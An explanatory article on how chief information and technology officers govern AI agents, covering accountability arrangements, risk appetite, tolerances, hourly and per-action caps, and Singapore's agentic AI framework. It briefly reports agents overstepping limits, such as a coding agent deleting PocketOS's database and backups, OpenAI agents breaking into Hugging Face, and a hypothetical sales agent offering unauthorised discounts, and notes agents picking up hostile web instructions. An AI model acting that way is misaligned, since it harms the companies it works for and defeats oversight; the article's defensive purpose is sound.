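# How a chief information, technology or digital officer governs AI agents inside a company

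## Technology executives, AI agents and risk appetite

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carries them out through tools. It can search a customer database, change an order or send a payment. Many large companies now run agents on live systems, and somebody in each company has to decide what an agent may access, put it into service, monitor it and take responsibility if it does harm. That job usually falls to a chief information officer, chief technology officer or chief digital officer, all called "technology executives" from here on. It combines running corporate computer systems with managing risk, two older fields that have separate vocabularies and often separate staff.

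### The executives

In most companies, the chief information officer (CIO) is the most senior person in charge of information technology, which covers the systems staff use and the networks, data and contracts behind them. William Synnott of the Bank of Boston and William Gruber, who had taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management, first defined the role in 1981. The chief technology officer (CTO) role grew out of the research laboratories that large corporations set up after the Second World War. CTOs still tend to oversee research, engineering and overall technical design, and at software companies they often run the teams that build the product. A chief digital officer (CDO) usually runs a company's websites, apps and other digital services for customers. CDO can also mean chief data officer, a separate job that covers what information the company collects, keeps and uses.

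Companies combine these titles in different ways. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 senior technology leaders, quotes a chief digital and technology officer at the LEGO Group, a chief technology and data officer at Allianz Spain, and both a chief digital information officer and a CTO at Philip Morris International. The consultancy BCG expects some companies to share the AI mandate among several such executives, and considers the title less important than the mandate. That seems right for agents, because what matters is which executive can grant and revoke an agent's access to a live system.

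Three other officers have roles close to the CIO's. The chief information security officer protects the company's data and systems, and reports either to the CIO or to the chief executive. Reporting to the CIO can be awkward, since the security chief may have to object to a risky agent that their own boss wants to launch. The chief risk officer, found mostly in banks and insurers, oversees how the whole company identifies and measures risk but does not run the systems. The chief AI officer is the newest of these posts and the least settled. In TechTarget's *AI surge fuels dramatic transformation of CIO role*, Hrishikesh Pippadipally, the CIO of an accounting firm, said that most companies need a separate AI chief only when AI is a core product or source of revenue, a view that clearly suits CIOs' own interests. Fiona Mark, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was more open to the post,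 for instance where the CIO is already busy with another large change.

### What an agent does

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "I've moved. Please send my order to 14 Mill Lane." The shop has given its agent the standing goal of settling delivery requests. The agent's software passes the message and the shop's instructions to an AI model. The model produces a plan to find the customer, check whether the order has left the warehouse, change the address and confirm the change.

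The agent then makes a series of tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. The first searches the customer database by email address and returns a customer number. The second looks up the parcel in the order system and finds that it is packed but not yet dispatched. The third writes the new address into the delivery record, and the fourth sends the customer an email. The result of each call goes back to the model before the next step, so the model can change its plan. If the parcel had already gone, the agent might have asked the courier to redirect it. A van will now take the parcel to Mill Lane, though no employee has read the customer's message.

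The example contains all the parts of an agent listed in the Singapore government's framework, which the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises these parts as a model, instructions, a memory of earlier interactions, an ability to plan, and tools. The tools matter in practice because they let an agent act on its mistakes. An agent that confuses two customers called J. Smith sends a parcel to the wrong one, whereas a chatbot without tools could only have drafted a reply containing the mistake, which a member of staff might have caught.

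AI agents differ in several ways from software such as the web forms that shops have used for decades to let customers change their addresses. Those forms did not require a new branch of governance.

A web form runs the same code for every customer, so a tester who has checked a case knows what will happen the next time it comes up. An AI model can produce a different plan when the wording of a request changes slightly, and sometimes even when it stays the same. The model also bases its output on the customer's message, so a fraudster can use that message to steer it. Testing an agent therefore gives an estimated failure rate, not a guarantee. If 1,000 trial requests produce no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A shop with 1,000 requests a day could then average up to three wrong changes daily, assuming the real requests resemble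 the trial ones.

The agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords or digital keys that open the database, and it uses them on somebody else's authority. If it works under an employee's login, the database log will show that the employee made the change. How to handle this is still unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, asked industry basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify them. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

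Speed is another risk. The IBM Institute for Business Value estimates that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day, and the companies it surveyed expect to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. Both figures are rough. The companies are very large, averaging $14.4 billion in revenue, and the study's growth rates are inconsistent (38% overall, but 60% to 87% across regions). IBM also sells tools for governing AI. Even so, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and goes wrong at midnight will have made more than 300 decisions by eight in the morning.

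Finally, the model an agent runs on can change. Most companies rent their models from a supplier, and suppliers release new versions and withdraw old ones on their own timetable. The shop's agent may start handling an ambiguous message differently even though the shop hasn't changed its own code. Companies also replace models by choice. Technology leaders in the IBM survey put a model's average useful life at roughly 14 months, and 71% named the arrival of better models as the main reason for replacing one. In either case, the tests done at launch were run on a different system from the one now in use.

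### Who answers to whom

A company's board of directors answers to the shareholders for how the company is run, but delegates the running of it, with the money and staff required, to the chief executive, who delegates the technology part to the technology executive. The technology executive reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board. A 2020 position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets out this arrangement. It describes the chief executive as the usual link between the board and management, though other senior managers may also deal with the board often.

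When a company delegates work, the accountable person answers for the result and the responsible people do the work. At the online shop, an engineer is responsible for connecting the agent to the order system, and a customer service manager is responsible for going through its errors each morning. If the shop has made the technology executive accountable for the agent, that executive has to explain a misdirected parcel to the chief executive, and remains accountable even if the engineer set the agent up wrong. Many companies record these roles in a chart that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform. By convention, each task has only one accountable person.

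Official texts and companies are not always so strict. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, assigns managers "ownership, responsibility and accountability" for risks in a single phrase. In the IBM survey, two-thirds of the technology leaders said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control.

A second arrangement separates the people who run a risk from the people who check on them. British financial regulators noticed in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", and the IIA spread the idea internationally from 2013. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020, reasoning that companies also have to take risks to succeed. It published a new version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, but Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) points out that the core is the same.

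Managers and operating staff, who run the activity and own its risks, form the first line. The second line consists of specialists, for example in risk or compliance, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal audit is the third line. It examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. Unlike the second line, it is independent of management. For the shop's agent, the technology executive and the customer service department are in the first line. The chief risk officer's staff, in the second, would draft the company's policy on agents and ask why this one needs to see payment details. Auditors would later test whether the company had followed the policy. All three lines work at the same time.

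The three lines are harder to separate in a technology department. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, complains that the 2026 definition of the second line is so wide that it is hard to tell who falls outside it. One of his examples is information security, where a team designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, but also advises and challenges other departments, which is second-line work. A security team that wrote the access rules for the shop's agent is badly placed to judge whether those rules are too loose. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes second-line staff as keeping enough organisational separation to notice emerging risks. In practice, that probably means giving the two jobs to different people.

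### The vocabulary of risk

Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk that a board says the company will take to reach its aims. It can be expressed as a number, but is often written as a sentence. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional global retailer that customers associate with reliability. Its leaders say that disruptions to any customer-facing website must be minimized.

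That sentence alone is not enough to run a website, because it doesn't specify how much disruption is too much. A tolerance sets a measurable limit based on the appetite. In the same example, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours that affect no more than 5% of their customers.

To extend the example, suppose one region has two million customers, so that 5% is 100,000 people. Faulty software updates are a common cause of outages, so the company rules that no update may go to more than 80,000 customers at once, and that staff must reverse any update that has kept the site down for three hours. These rules are limits, which restrict a particular activity so that the company stays within its tolerance with some room to spare. A control enforces a limit or detects a breach of it. Here, the release software blocks any update to more than 80,000 customers at once, and an alarm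 alerts an engineer when the site goes down. Management might also track a risk indicator, such as the largest share of customers affected by a single outage each month, with a warning at 3%.

People use these terms differently, which can cause misunderstandings. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, avoids the word "tolerance" because authors use it in different ways. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines a "risk limit" as the share of a company's total appetite allotted to a business line or category of risk, which is closer to a "tolerance" as used here. The IIA uses "control" more broadly, to cover any action that manages risk and makes the company more likely to reach its objectives. A technology executive at a bank should check what a colleague means by "limit" before agreeing to one on an agent.

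### Three duties

Under the FSB's principles, the board approves the risk appetite statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn it into targets and constraints for the business. The technology executive has no separate role. That was reasonable in 2013, when the constraints mostly applied to people, who could read them and use some judgement. An AI agent works within permissions and caps set in software, usually by the technology executive's staff. The last step, turning the board's statement into software settings, has therefore become part of the technology executive's job. Forrester's *The AI CIO Will Govern Outcomes At Scale* goes further and predicts that companies will compete on how quickly and consistently they do this. Forrester sells advice to CIOs, and its prediction is untested, but companies have to take this step whether or not it gives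 them a competitive advantage.

Technology executives must also put in place the people and systems that enforce these limits. The operating model is the arrangement of roles, decision rights, funding, processes and shared technology that a company uses to build and run its agents. A decision right is a named role's recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as letting an agent change addresses without asking anyone. The shop needs someone to hold that right, someone to pay for the monitoring, and someone who can switch the agent off, even on a Sunday night.

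The technology executive's remaining duty, when an agent has done harm, is to establish what it did and on whose authority, and to explain this to the chief executive and the board, and perhaps to a regulator or a court. They will ask what limits were in place, who had agreed to them, and whether the controls worked. Good answers depend on records the company was keeping before anything went wrong.

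## Who is accountable for an agent inside the company

Companies have not settled who should answer for an agent that does harm. Some hold the technology executive accountable for every agent. Others appoint a chief AI officer, make department heads accountable for the agents that do their department's work, or give the decisions to a committee. *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026), in which the British standards and certification body BSI summarises its research, lists all four arrangements and suggests that none has emerged as the best.

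Which executive is accountable varies with company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 security chiefs by IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiter Artico Search. The survey asked who held primary accountability for AI governance, a wider subject than agents. At companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, respondents named the CIO most often, at 38%. At smaller companies, 26% named the security chief and 20% the CIO. At companies above $10 billion, 22% named a chief AI officer or head of AI and 18% the CIO, but only 73 respondents worked at companies that large, so the difference is about three people. In each size group, between 15% and 19% said no single executive was accountable.

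### The technology executive

The practical case for putting all agents under the technology executive is that the executive's staff usually run the platform agents work on, keep its logs and can cut off an agent's access. The person who runs both the sales and finance systems can also see conflicts that neither department head can see in full, such as a sales agent extending a customer's credit while a finance agent is freezing the same account.

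Tim Crawford, who advises CIOs on strategy, argues in IBM's Korean-language article on chief AI officers, *최고 AI 책임자(CAIO)의 부상과 ROI*, that a CIO or chief executive can sometimes lead AI well if accountability is clear and departments cooperate. His clients are CIOs, so he has some interest in the answer. ITWeb's *Chief AI officer* accepts the idea only if the company makes AI an explicit part of the executive's mandate, with the authority to challenge business strategy. CIOs already handle security, daily service and the replacement of old systems, so if the company just assumes they will also handle AI, it will get only the attention left over from those duties.

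A technology executive rarely knows whether an agent is doing the work well. An engineer can confirm that an insurer's agent paid a claim promptly and to the right account, but a claims manager has to judge whether the company should have paid it. The executive may not even know the agent exists. More than two-thirds of the technology leaders surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value said business units bypass IT to adopt AI.

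### A chief AI officer

The chief AI officer role has spread quickly. Hale reports in *2026 is the year CEOs must rewire the C-suite* that about three-quarters of the companies in an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives now have one, up from 26% in 2025. Some of that growth comes from executives who hold the title alongside another one. At SAP, for instance, the chief technology officer is also the chief AI officer.

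Supporters of making one executive accountable argue that agents work across departments, so somebody has to settle disputes between departments and give the board a single answer. Dayaratna (2026), in *The Chief AI Officer*, wants that executive to be accountable for strategy, outcomes, risk and scale. Dayaratna works for the research firm IDC, but Microsoft sponsored the document and uses its last page to advertise Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. The document's data give this argument little support. When IDC asked 903 respondents what most often kept them from getting full value from AI, no more than 21% chose unclear ownership and accountability.

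The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) also recommends a chief AI officer "with real authority". It reports that chief executives who reorganised their leadership in this and other ways had scaled up 10% more AI initiatives than the rest. This measures how much AI a company uses, and a company could score well without anyone being accountable for any harm its AI causes.

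Chief AI officers often lack authority over the agents they are meant to govern. Some told Alexandra Nasif, an IBM consultant, that they felt stranded on an island, according to IBM's *CAIOとCEOの連携*, an article in Japanese. A finance chief controls the finances, but a chief AI officer does not automatically own the agents that other departments deploy, and often has to rely on persuasion. Crawford sees a repeat of the rush to appoint chief digital officers about a decade ago, when companies hired outsiders who did not understand the business well enough and the work often went back to the CIO. Three-quarters of companies may have a chief AI officer, but even among the largest companies in the IANS and Artico survey, only 22% treat that person as the main owner of AI governance. The two figures come from different samples, though the samples probably don't differ enough to explain the gap.

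The job also carries a conflict of interest. Companies mostly appoint chief AI officers to get more AI into use. An executive judged on adoption has a reason to approve a doubtful agent, and few will refuse one if their bonus depends on approving it. Cherry Bekaert, an advisory firm, argues that the chief AI officer must be able to say no even when that reduces adoption.

### Heads of department

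A head of sales would have to answer for a salesperson who gave excessive discounts. It seems natural for the head of sales to answer for an agent that does the same, since the sales department sets the agent's goal, benefits from its work and knows what a sensible discount is.

Microsoft, which sells AI agents, has taken this idea furthest. Jared Spataro, one of its marketing chiefs, predicted in 2025 that every worker would become an "agent boss" who builds agents and delegates to them, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. The consultancy Crowe makes a more modest case in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*. It argues that one central owner does not suit AI that many teams build and use. It recommends a chart of who is responsible and accountable for each kind of AI risk, with a named person for every handoff between teams. Crowe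 advises companies on making these changes.

However, a department gets most of the benefit from its agent but may bear only part of the harm. If a sales agent leaks the customer database, the whole company suffers. A head of sales is also unlikely to be able to read the agent's logs or know whom to call when they look wrong. In a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, reported by ITPro, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

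At Schneider Electric, the energy technology company, a central AI team sets strategy, standards and tools, and the business units carry out the projects, according to IBM's Korean article. This reduces duplicated spending, but the company still has to decide who is accountable when a unit follows the standards and its agent causes harm anyway.

### A committee

IBM (2025) advised companies to set up a cross-company "AI Board" to define ethical principles and risk appetite and review the riskier uses of AI before launch. Departments could go ahead with other uses on their own. A committee brings in lawyers, security staff and business staff before the company has spent much money, and no single executive has all of their expertise. However, the company's board of directors should set the risk appetite. Half of organisations have a committee for AI governance, according to IANS's *The CISO's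 Expanding AI Mandate* (2026).

By June 2026 the IBM Institute for Business Value was warning that approval committees cannot keep up when companies release agents continuously. IBM has a commercial reason to prefer automated controls, but its point about speed is correct. A company can heed the warning and still keep a committee if the committee writes the rules and reviews only the rare difficult case.

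Committees are also hard to hold accountable. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* describes companies where the answer to who owns AI risk is "everyone, which means no one". If nine people approved an agent, each can say that the other eight agreed. Nor can a committee be reached quickly if something goes wrong at night. Committees work better when they advise one person who has the authority to decide.

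### What the two IBM surveys found

The IBM Institute for Business Value, with Oxford Economics, surveyed technology leaders in 33 countries and territories between January and April 2026. The best-known result is that two-thirds of them (67%, according to People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems*) are accountable for something they do not fully control. The study refers to "outcomes in systems", which could include a payroll system with no AI in it, while the press release, IBM (2026), refers to "AI systems".

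Other answers suggest that the problem is real. In the same survey, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it, and 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their governance. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year, although 80% had orders from the chief executive to transform the business.

The companies reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM counts any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, so a wrongly addressed email counts. About nine of the 54 (17%) took more than four hours to contain. IBM also reports that 37% of incidents led to data exposure or a security breach, 33% to failures that spread from one system to others, 17% to compliance problems and 13% to a loss of trust. It is unclear from the study whether these are shares of all incidents or only of the serious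 ones. According to the press release, they are shares of the serious ones, which would mean three or four data exposures a year at the average company, rather than the 20 implied by counting all incidents.

Even 54 incidents a year looks too low. By IBM's figures, the average company now has about 1,200 agents. If each made only 100 decisions a day, the bottom of IBM's range, there would have been one incident for roughly every 800,000 decisions. Companies had fewer agents earlier in the year, but that cannot explain much of this low rate. More likely, companies notice only some of what goes wrong, as one would expect where IT cannot track what teams deploy.

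For IBM's second survey, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives of all kinds, not just technology leaders, in September 2026. They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Investing News Network's *IBM Study* reports that respondents named the CIO or CTO more often than anyone else as responsible for adverse outcomes from AI agents, but only 17% did so. If each person chose one answer, they gave at least six different answers between them. Yet 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Assigning that responsibility evidently doesn't make clear to managers who is accountable for a particular agent.

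In the same survey, 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% reported changing AI governance policy in response. Only 35% were running agents in production, so many of these incidents must have involved other kinds of AI. Market Business News adds that an incident reaching senior leaders shows only that someone escalated it, and that a company that didn't change its policy may still have fixed the software or retrained its staff.

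IBM sells AI governance products, and its surveys tend to find a shortage of AI governance, but that doesn't make the answers false. Surveys like these can show what executives at large companies believe and are reasonably good at showing disagreement. The finding that no role comes close to a majority is fairly reliable, because the IANS and Artico survey found the same with different respondents and a different sponsor. But executives' recollections cannot establish how often agents fail. IBM also chooses the questions and which answers to publicise, and its release gives the share only for the CIO or CTO.

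The surveys also cannot show that buying governance tools works. IBM reports that companies with controls built into their systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and have operating margins 18% higher. But a profitable company with good engineers would probably have both the controls and the agents, and IBM cautions that the associations in its study do not prove causation.

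### Accountability and authority

Many writers on this subject agree that nobody should be accountable for an agent without matching authority over it. The rule is fair, and it is also practical. An executive who cannot stop an agent cannot reduce the harm it does, so blaming that executive afterwards will not prevent the next failure.

The rule fails if taken literally, though. A board holds the chief executive accountable for the company even though the chief executive does not control what each employee does. Nobody fully controls an agent either, since its model can respond differently to the same request and a supplier may replace the model. If accountability required full control, nobody would be accountable for agents, and every executive could blame a colleague's system. IBM's 67% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because we should not expect a technology executive at a large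 company to control everything fully.

A more useful version of the rule requires owners to have specific powers. Reco, a security software vendor, says real owners can see what AI is running, stop it, pay for the fix, and personally lose something when it fails. Reco doesn't list the power to refuse a launch, which may be the most valuable because an executive who has it can hold an agent back until the company grants the others.

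Each of the four arrangements falls short of this test in a different way. Heads of department have the budget but often cannot see what the agent is doing, and many chief AI officers cannot stop it. Individual committee members have little to lose. Technology executives can usually see and stop the agents on their own platform, which is a good reason to give them much of the job. But they may have no power over the sales target that made an agent too generous. In that case, the company can either give the technology executive a say in the target or make the head of sales answer for its effects. UK banks must record in writing how senior managers divide such responsibilities, and other companies could usefully do the same.

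### The security chief

Some people want to make the chief information security officer (CISO) answerable for agents. IANS, which sells advice to CISOs, argues that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO" because security leaders combine technical knowledge with experience of managing risk across departments. Splunk, which sells security software, reports in *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* that 96% of CISOs are already responsible for AI governance and risk management. That figure comes from a survey of 650 CISOs in July and August 2025, according to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026).

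This is hard to reconcile with the IANS and Artico survey, in which between 7% and 26% of security chiefs held primary accountability. The wording probably explains the difference. Almost every security chief does some work on AI governance and can truthfully say they are responsible for it, but far fewer have to answer for the result.

Opponents fear that the security chief will become a scapegoat, a word TechTarget uses in the headline *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026). After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that one team may own the weakness, another the affected system, and a third the response. It cites a survey by the cloud company Fastly in which 73% of organisations said the security chief was ultimately accountable for a breach. Only 43% said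 ownership was clear, and another 43% said it was not.

The opponents have the better case, at least for agents in general, because many agent failures involve no breach. An agent that approves the wrong refund may be using valid credentials exactly as intended, and a security chief has no special knowledge of refunds. A security chief could also be held accountable for an agent after a superior overruled their objections to it. According to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), 64% of security chiefs report into IT, typically to the CIO or CTO. Deloitte, which sells consulting on the subject, proposes that security chiefs help set the controls and escalation rules without becoming the default owner of the business outcome.

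### A sales agent with three owners

Suppose a company that services office printers wants an agent to persuade customers to renew their annual contracts, worth £5,000 each. The head of sales sets the goal of raising the renewal rate. IT provides the platform, and the security team issues credentials for the pricing system. One weekend the agent offers 400 customers a 40% discount, though the head of sales intended a maximum of 10%. If all 400 accept, the company will lose an extra £1,500 on each contract, or £600,000 in total.

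Suppose a company's AI agent offers customers 40% discounts. The sales team can truthfully say it never asked for them, the platform team can say the system ran without a fault, and the security team can say the credentials were valid and nobody broke in. Each team has a defence because nobody had decided how large a discount the agent could offer.

Deloitte recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and that a map of decision rights show who can approve the system and who can pause it. Here the head of sales would be the business owner and the technology executive the technical owner. One of the chief risk officer's staff would oversee the risk. The map might look like this:

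| Decision | Who decides | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is for, and which customers it may contact | Head of sales | A budget that covers upkeep as well as launch |
| The largest discount it may offer alone | Head of sales, within the company's tolerance | A daily report of discounts offered |
| Whether the cap works and the agent can go live | Technology executive | The right to refuse a launch |
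| What the agent's credentials open, and when they expire | Security chief | The right to revoke them without asking sales or IT |
| Stopping the agent in an emergency | IT engineer on duty | Permission to act before telephoning a manager |
| Restarting it | Technology executive | An account of what went wrong |
| Whether to honour a mistaken offer | Head of sales | A list of the customers affected |
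| A launch that the security chief opposes | Chief executive | The objection in writing |

The last row gives the security chief a way round a boss who wants to launch.

The chief executive can now trace responsibility for the £600,000. If the head of sales never set a cap, the mistake was in sales. If the head of sales set a 10% cap but it existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model could fail to follow, then the technology executive approved an agent whose cap did not work and has to explain why. The security chief may also have to answer for the mistake if the team copied a senior salesperson's access, which let the agent set any price.

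The head of sales should still answer for the result as a whole, because the agent was doing sales work towards a sales target. The IBM Institute for Business Value similarly assigns outcomes to business teams and shared controls to platform teams. The technology executive is responsible for those controls on every agent the company runs, and for refusing to launch any agent that has no owner.

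## Turning a board's risk appetite into limits on an agent

In the printer example, the head of sales could choose the agent's largest discount only within the company's tolerance. Somebody has to set that tolerance first, and it should follow from the risk appetite the board has agreed. The retailer in the earlier example went from an appetite to a tolerance, a limit, a control and a risk indicator. An agent needs the same steps, but someone also has to test each control, keep evidence that it works, and report the indicator to the board so that directors can see whether the company is staying within the risk they accepted.

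Most companies probably don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* argues that agent failures are mostly operational risk events, the category banks and insurers already use for losses from failed processes, people and systems. A wrong refund costs the same whether an agent or a clerk issued it. GARP, a professional body for risk managers, likewise recommends starting from the company's existing list of risks, writing a short appetite statement for each critical one and attaching indicators to it.

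### Why a sentence is not enough

Suppose the board of an online shop writes, "We have a low appetite for customer harm." Like the retailer's sentence about disruptions, this statement has no number in it. It also leaves open what counts as harm, who should look for it and what happens if there is too much.

The shop could decide that a customer is harmed when the agent refuses a valid refund request, and accept this for up to 1% of valid requests in any month. The head of customer service owns the limit and has staff check a sample of refusals. If the rate goes above 1%, the agent loses the power to refuse, and staff handle every refusal until the owner is satisfied that the fault is fixed. The company can now enforce the board's sentence, because it has a number, an owner who makes sure the sample is checked, and a consequence that stops the agent from carrying on as before after a breach.

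The FSB asks for much the same from banks, whose limits should be measurable and reportable, not ambiguous or subjective. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), the source of the earlier retailer example, describes a government agency that wants to protect its most important systems from known weaknesses. Its tolerance is that staff must fix the most severe weaknesses within 14 days of discovery. Another NIST example is weaker because the tolerance requires an internet provider to apply software fixes "within deadlines" and test them well, but doesn't specify the deadlines or how much testing is enough.

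The FSB warns against setting the limit simply by copying other companies or adopting a regulator's figure. The cost of errors before the agent took over is often a better guide. Suppose the shop's staff handled 2,000 refunds a day and got 0.5% of them wrong, at an average cost of £40 per error, or £146,000 a year. A board that accepts £100,000 a year in agent errors is asking the agent to do better than the staff did. The board might also cap the loss from any one event at £50,000, because a sudden large loss suggests that the company has lost control of the agent.

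### The refund agent

The shop's agent takes over the 2,000 refunds a day, with a cap of £200 on each. In about 0.2% of them, the shop pays money it does not owe, and the average mistake is still £40. Four wrong refunds a day cost £160, or £58,400 a year, which is £41,600 below the annual tolerance.

The event tolerance is harder to meet. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent issue 20 refunds a minute, each for the maximum £200. The shop loses £4,000 a minute, so its loss reaches £50,000 after 12.5 minutes. If the engineer on duty takes 30 minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent, the agent will have issued 600 refunds, each within the £200 cap. The shop will have lost £120,000, which is more than the tolerance for the whole year.

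So the shop adds a £20,000 cap on total refunds in each clock hour, which its engineers build into the payment system. The system keeps a running total for the hour. If a refund would take that total above £20,000, the system refuses the request and alerts an engineer. The agent's credentials let it request refunds but not change the total or the cap. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends this separation in *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, arguing that transaction limits must sit where the model cannot rewrite them.

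A fault that begins at 10:55 now reaches the cap at 11:00. The agent then gets a fresh allowance and uses it up by 11:05, so the shop loses £40,000 and then nothing more until noon. Any fault that staff stop within an hour can cost no more than £40,000, because it falls in at most two clock hours. The engineer now has an hour to stop a fault instead of 12.5 minutes. However, a fault that ran into a third clock hour could cost £60,000, so the shop still needs someone who can stop the agent.

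The cap also has to leave room for ordinary business. If the average refund is £40, the agent pays out £80,000 a day, and a busy hour with a tenth of the day's refunds comes to £8,000. A product recall might push an hour's refunds past £20,000, and some customers would then have to wait.

A loss within the event tolerance can still breach the annual one. A year of ordinary errors plus one £40,000 event comes to £98,400, just within the annual tolerance. If the event were instead a £50,000 loss, which the event tolerance allows, the total would be £108,400, which exceeds the annual tolerance. A board that sets both figures should ask how many bad events the annual one is meant to cover.

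| Step | For the refund agent | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite | "We accept small errors in return for fast refunds, but not large sudden losses" | Board |
| Tolerance | £100,000 a year, and £50,000 from one event | Chief risk and finance officers propose it, board approves it |
| Limit | £200 a refund, and £20,000 a clock hour | Head of customer service and technology executive |
| Control | The payment system refuses any refund over either cap | Technology executive's staff |
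| Evidence | Attempts to break both caps, repeated after changes | Testers who did not build the caps |
| Indicator | Forecast loss for the year, and largest loss from one event | Chief risk officer's staff |

### Singapore's framework

The refund example starts after the shop has decided to use an agent. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to start earlier and ask whether an agent should do the job at all. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework, which MDDI announced in January 2026. IMDA released version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework as an addition to the country's non-binding guidance.

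Under IMDA's four-part framework, companies should assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, set technical controls, and give users the information and training to act responsibly. IMDA treats these parts as a cycle, so a company that finds something unexpected after launch should return to assessing and bounding the risks.

A company starts limiting an agent's risks by choosing its task. IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to undo. Other factors make a mistake more likely, including a complicated task, freedom to plan how to do it, several agents working together, or a supplier's product whose workings the company cannot inspect. Access to outside systems does both, because an agent that reads the web can pick up hostile instructions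 there and can also send data out. IMDA thinks ordinary software with fixed steps may be better for some tasks. By these criteria, the refund agent's job is simple but fairly risky, since it handles money and reads messages from strangers.

If the company goes ahead, IMDA recommends that it restrict the agent to the tools and data its task needs, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and contain the damage it could do if it malfunctions, for example by running it in an isolated environment. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. The company then has to judge whether it can tolerate the risk that remains.

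Dayos, a software company that contributed a case study, set limits on an agent that handles requests to its IT department by scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, on its own. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

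The framework is more helpful on limits than on tolerances. IMDA expects companies to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable but doesn't explain how, and the companies that supplied the case studies don't trace their limits to a loss that a board had agreed to bear. A shop could follow all of this advice and still not know whether its hourly cap should be £20,000 or £200,000.

### Types of limit

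Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. The refund agent needs to read orders and create refunds, but not change prices, so its credentials should not give it access to the pricing system. Narrow permissions are much harder to set for agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard because, as IMDA points out, such an agent can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser.

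A value limit caps a single action, like the £200 cap on refunds. An agent can easily get round it by accident, because five refunds of £200 on one order pay out £1,000. The shop therefore also needs a cap on total refunds per order, which could be the price the customer paid. A rate limit, such as the hourly cap, restricts the number or total value of actions over a period. The hourly cap was the only limit in the example that limited the damage from the faulty update.

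Data limits control what an agent can see. In another of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 runs its monthly payroll with an agent that never receives anyone's salary or bank details, so it cannot leak them. Separate secure hardware holds the details and does the calculations, and the agent gets only reference codes. Before each run, the human resources director also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology and is describing its own system, but the principle of keeping sensitive data from the agent is sound.

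Limits based on reversibility restrict an agent to actions the company can undo, or delay actions the company can't undo. The shop could hold each refund for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. If staff caught a fault within 30 minutes of the first wrong refund, they could cancel all the wrong refunds and lose no money, but every customer would wait half an hour longer.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and all its backups in April 2026 when a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted them, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours. An engineer could hardly have stepped in that quickly, but the company could have restored its data if it had kept a backup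 that the agent's credentials could not open.

### Why a prompt is not a limit

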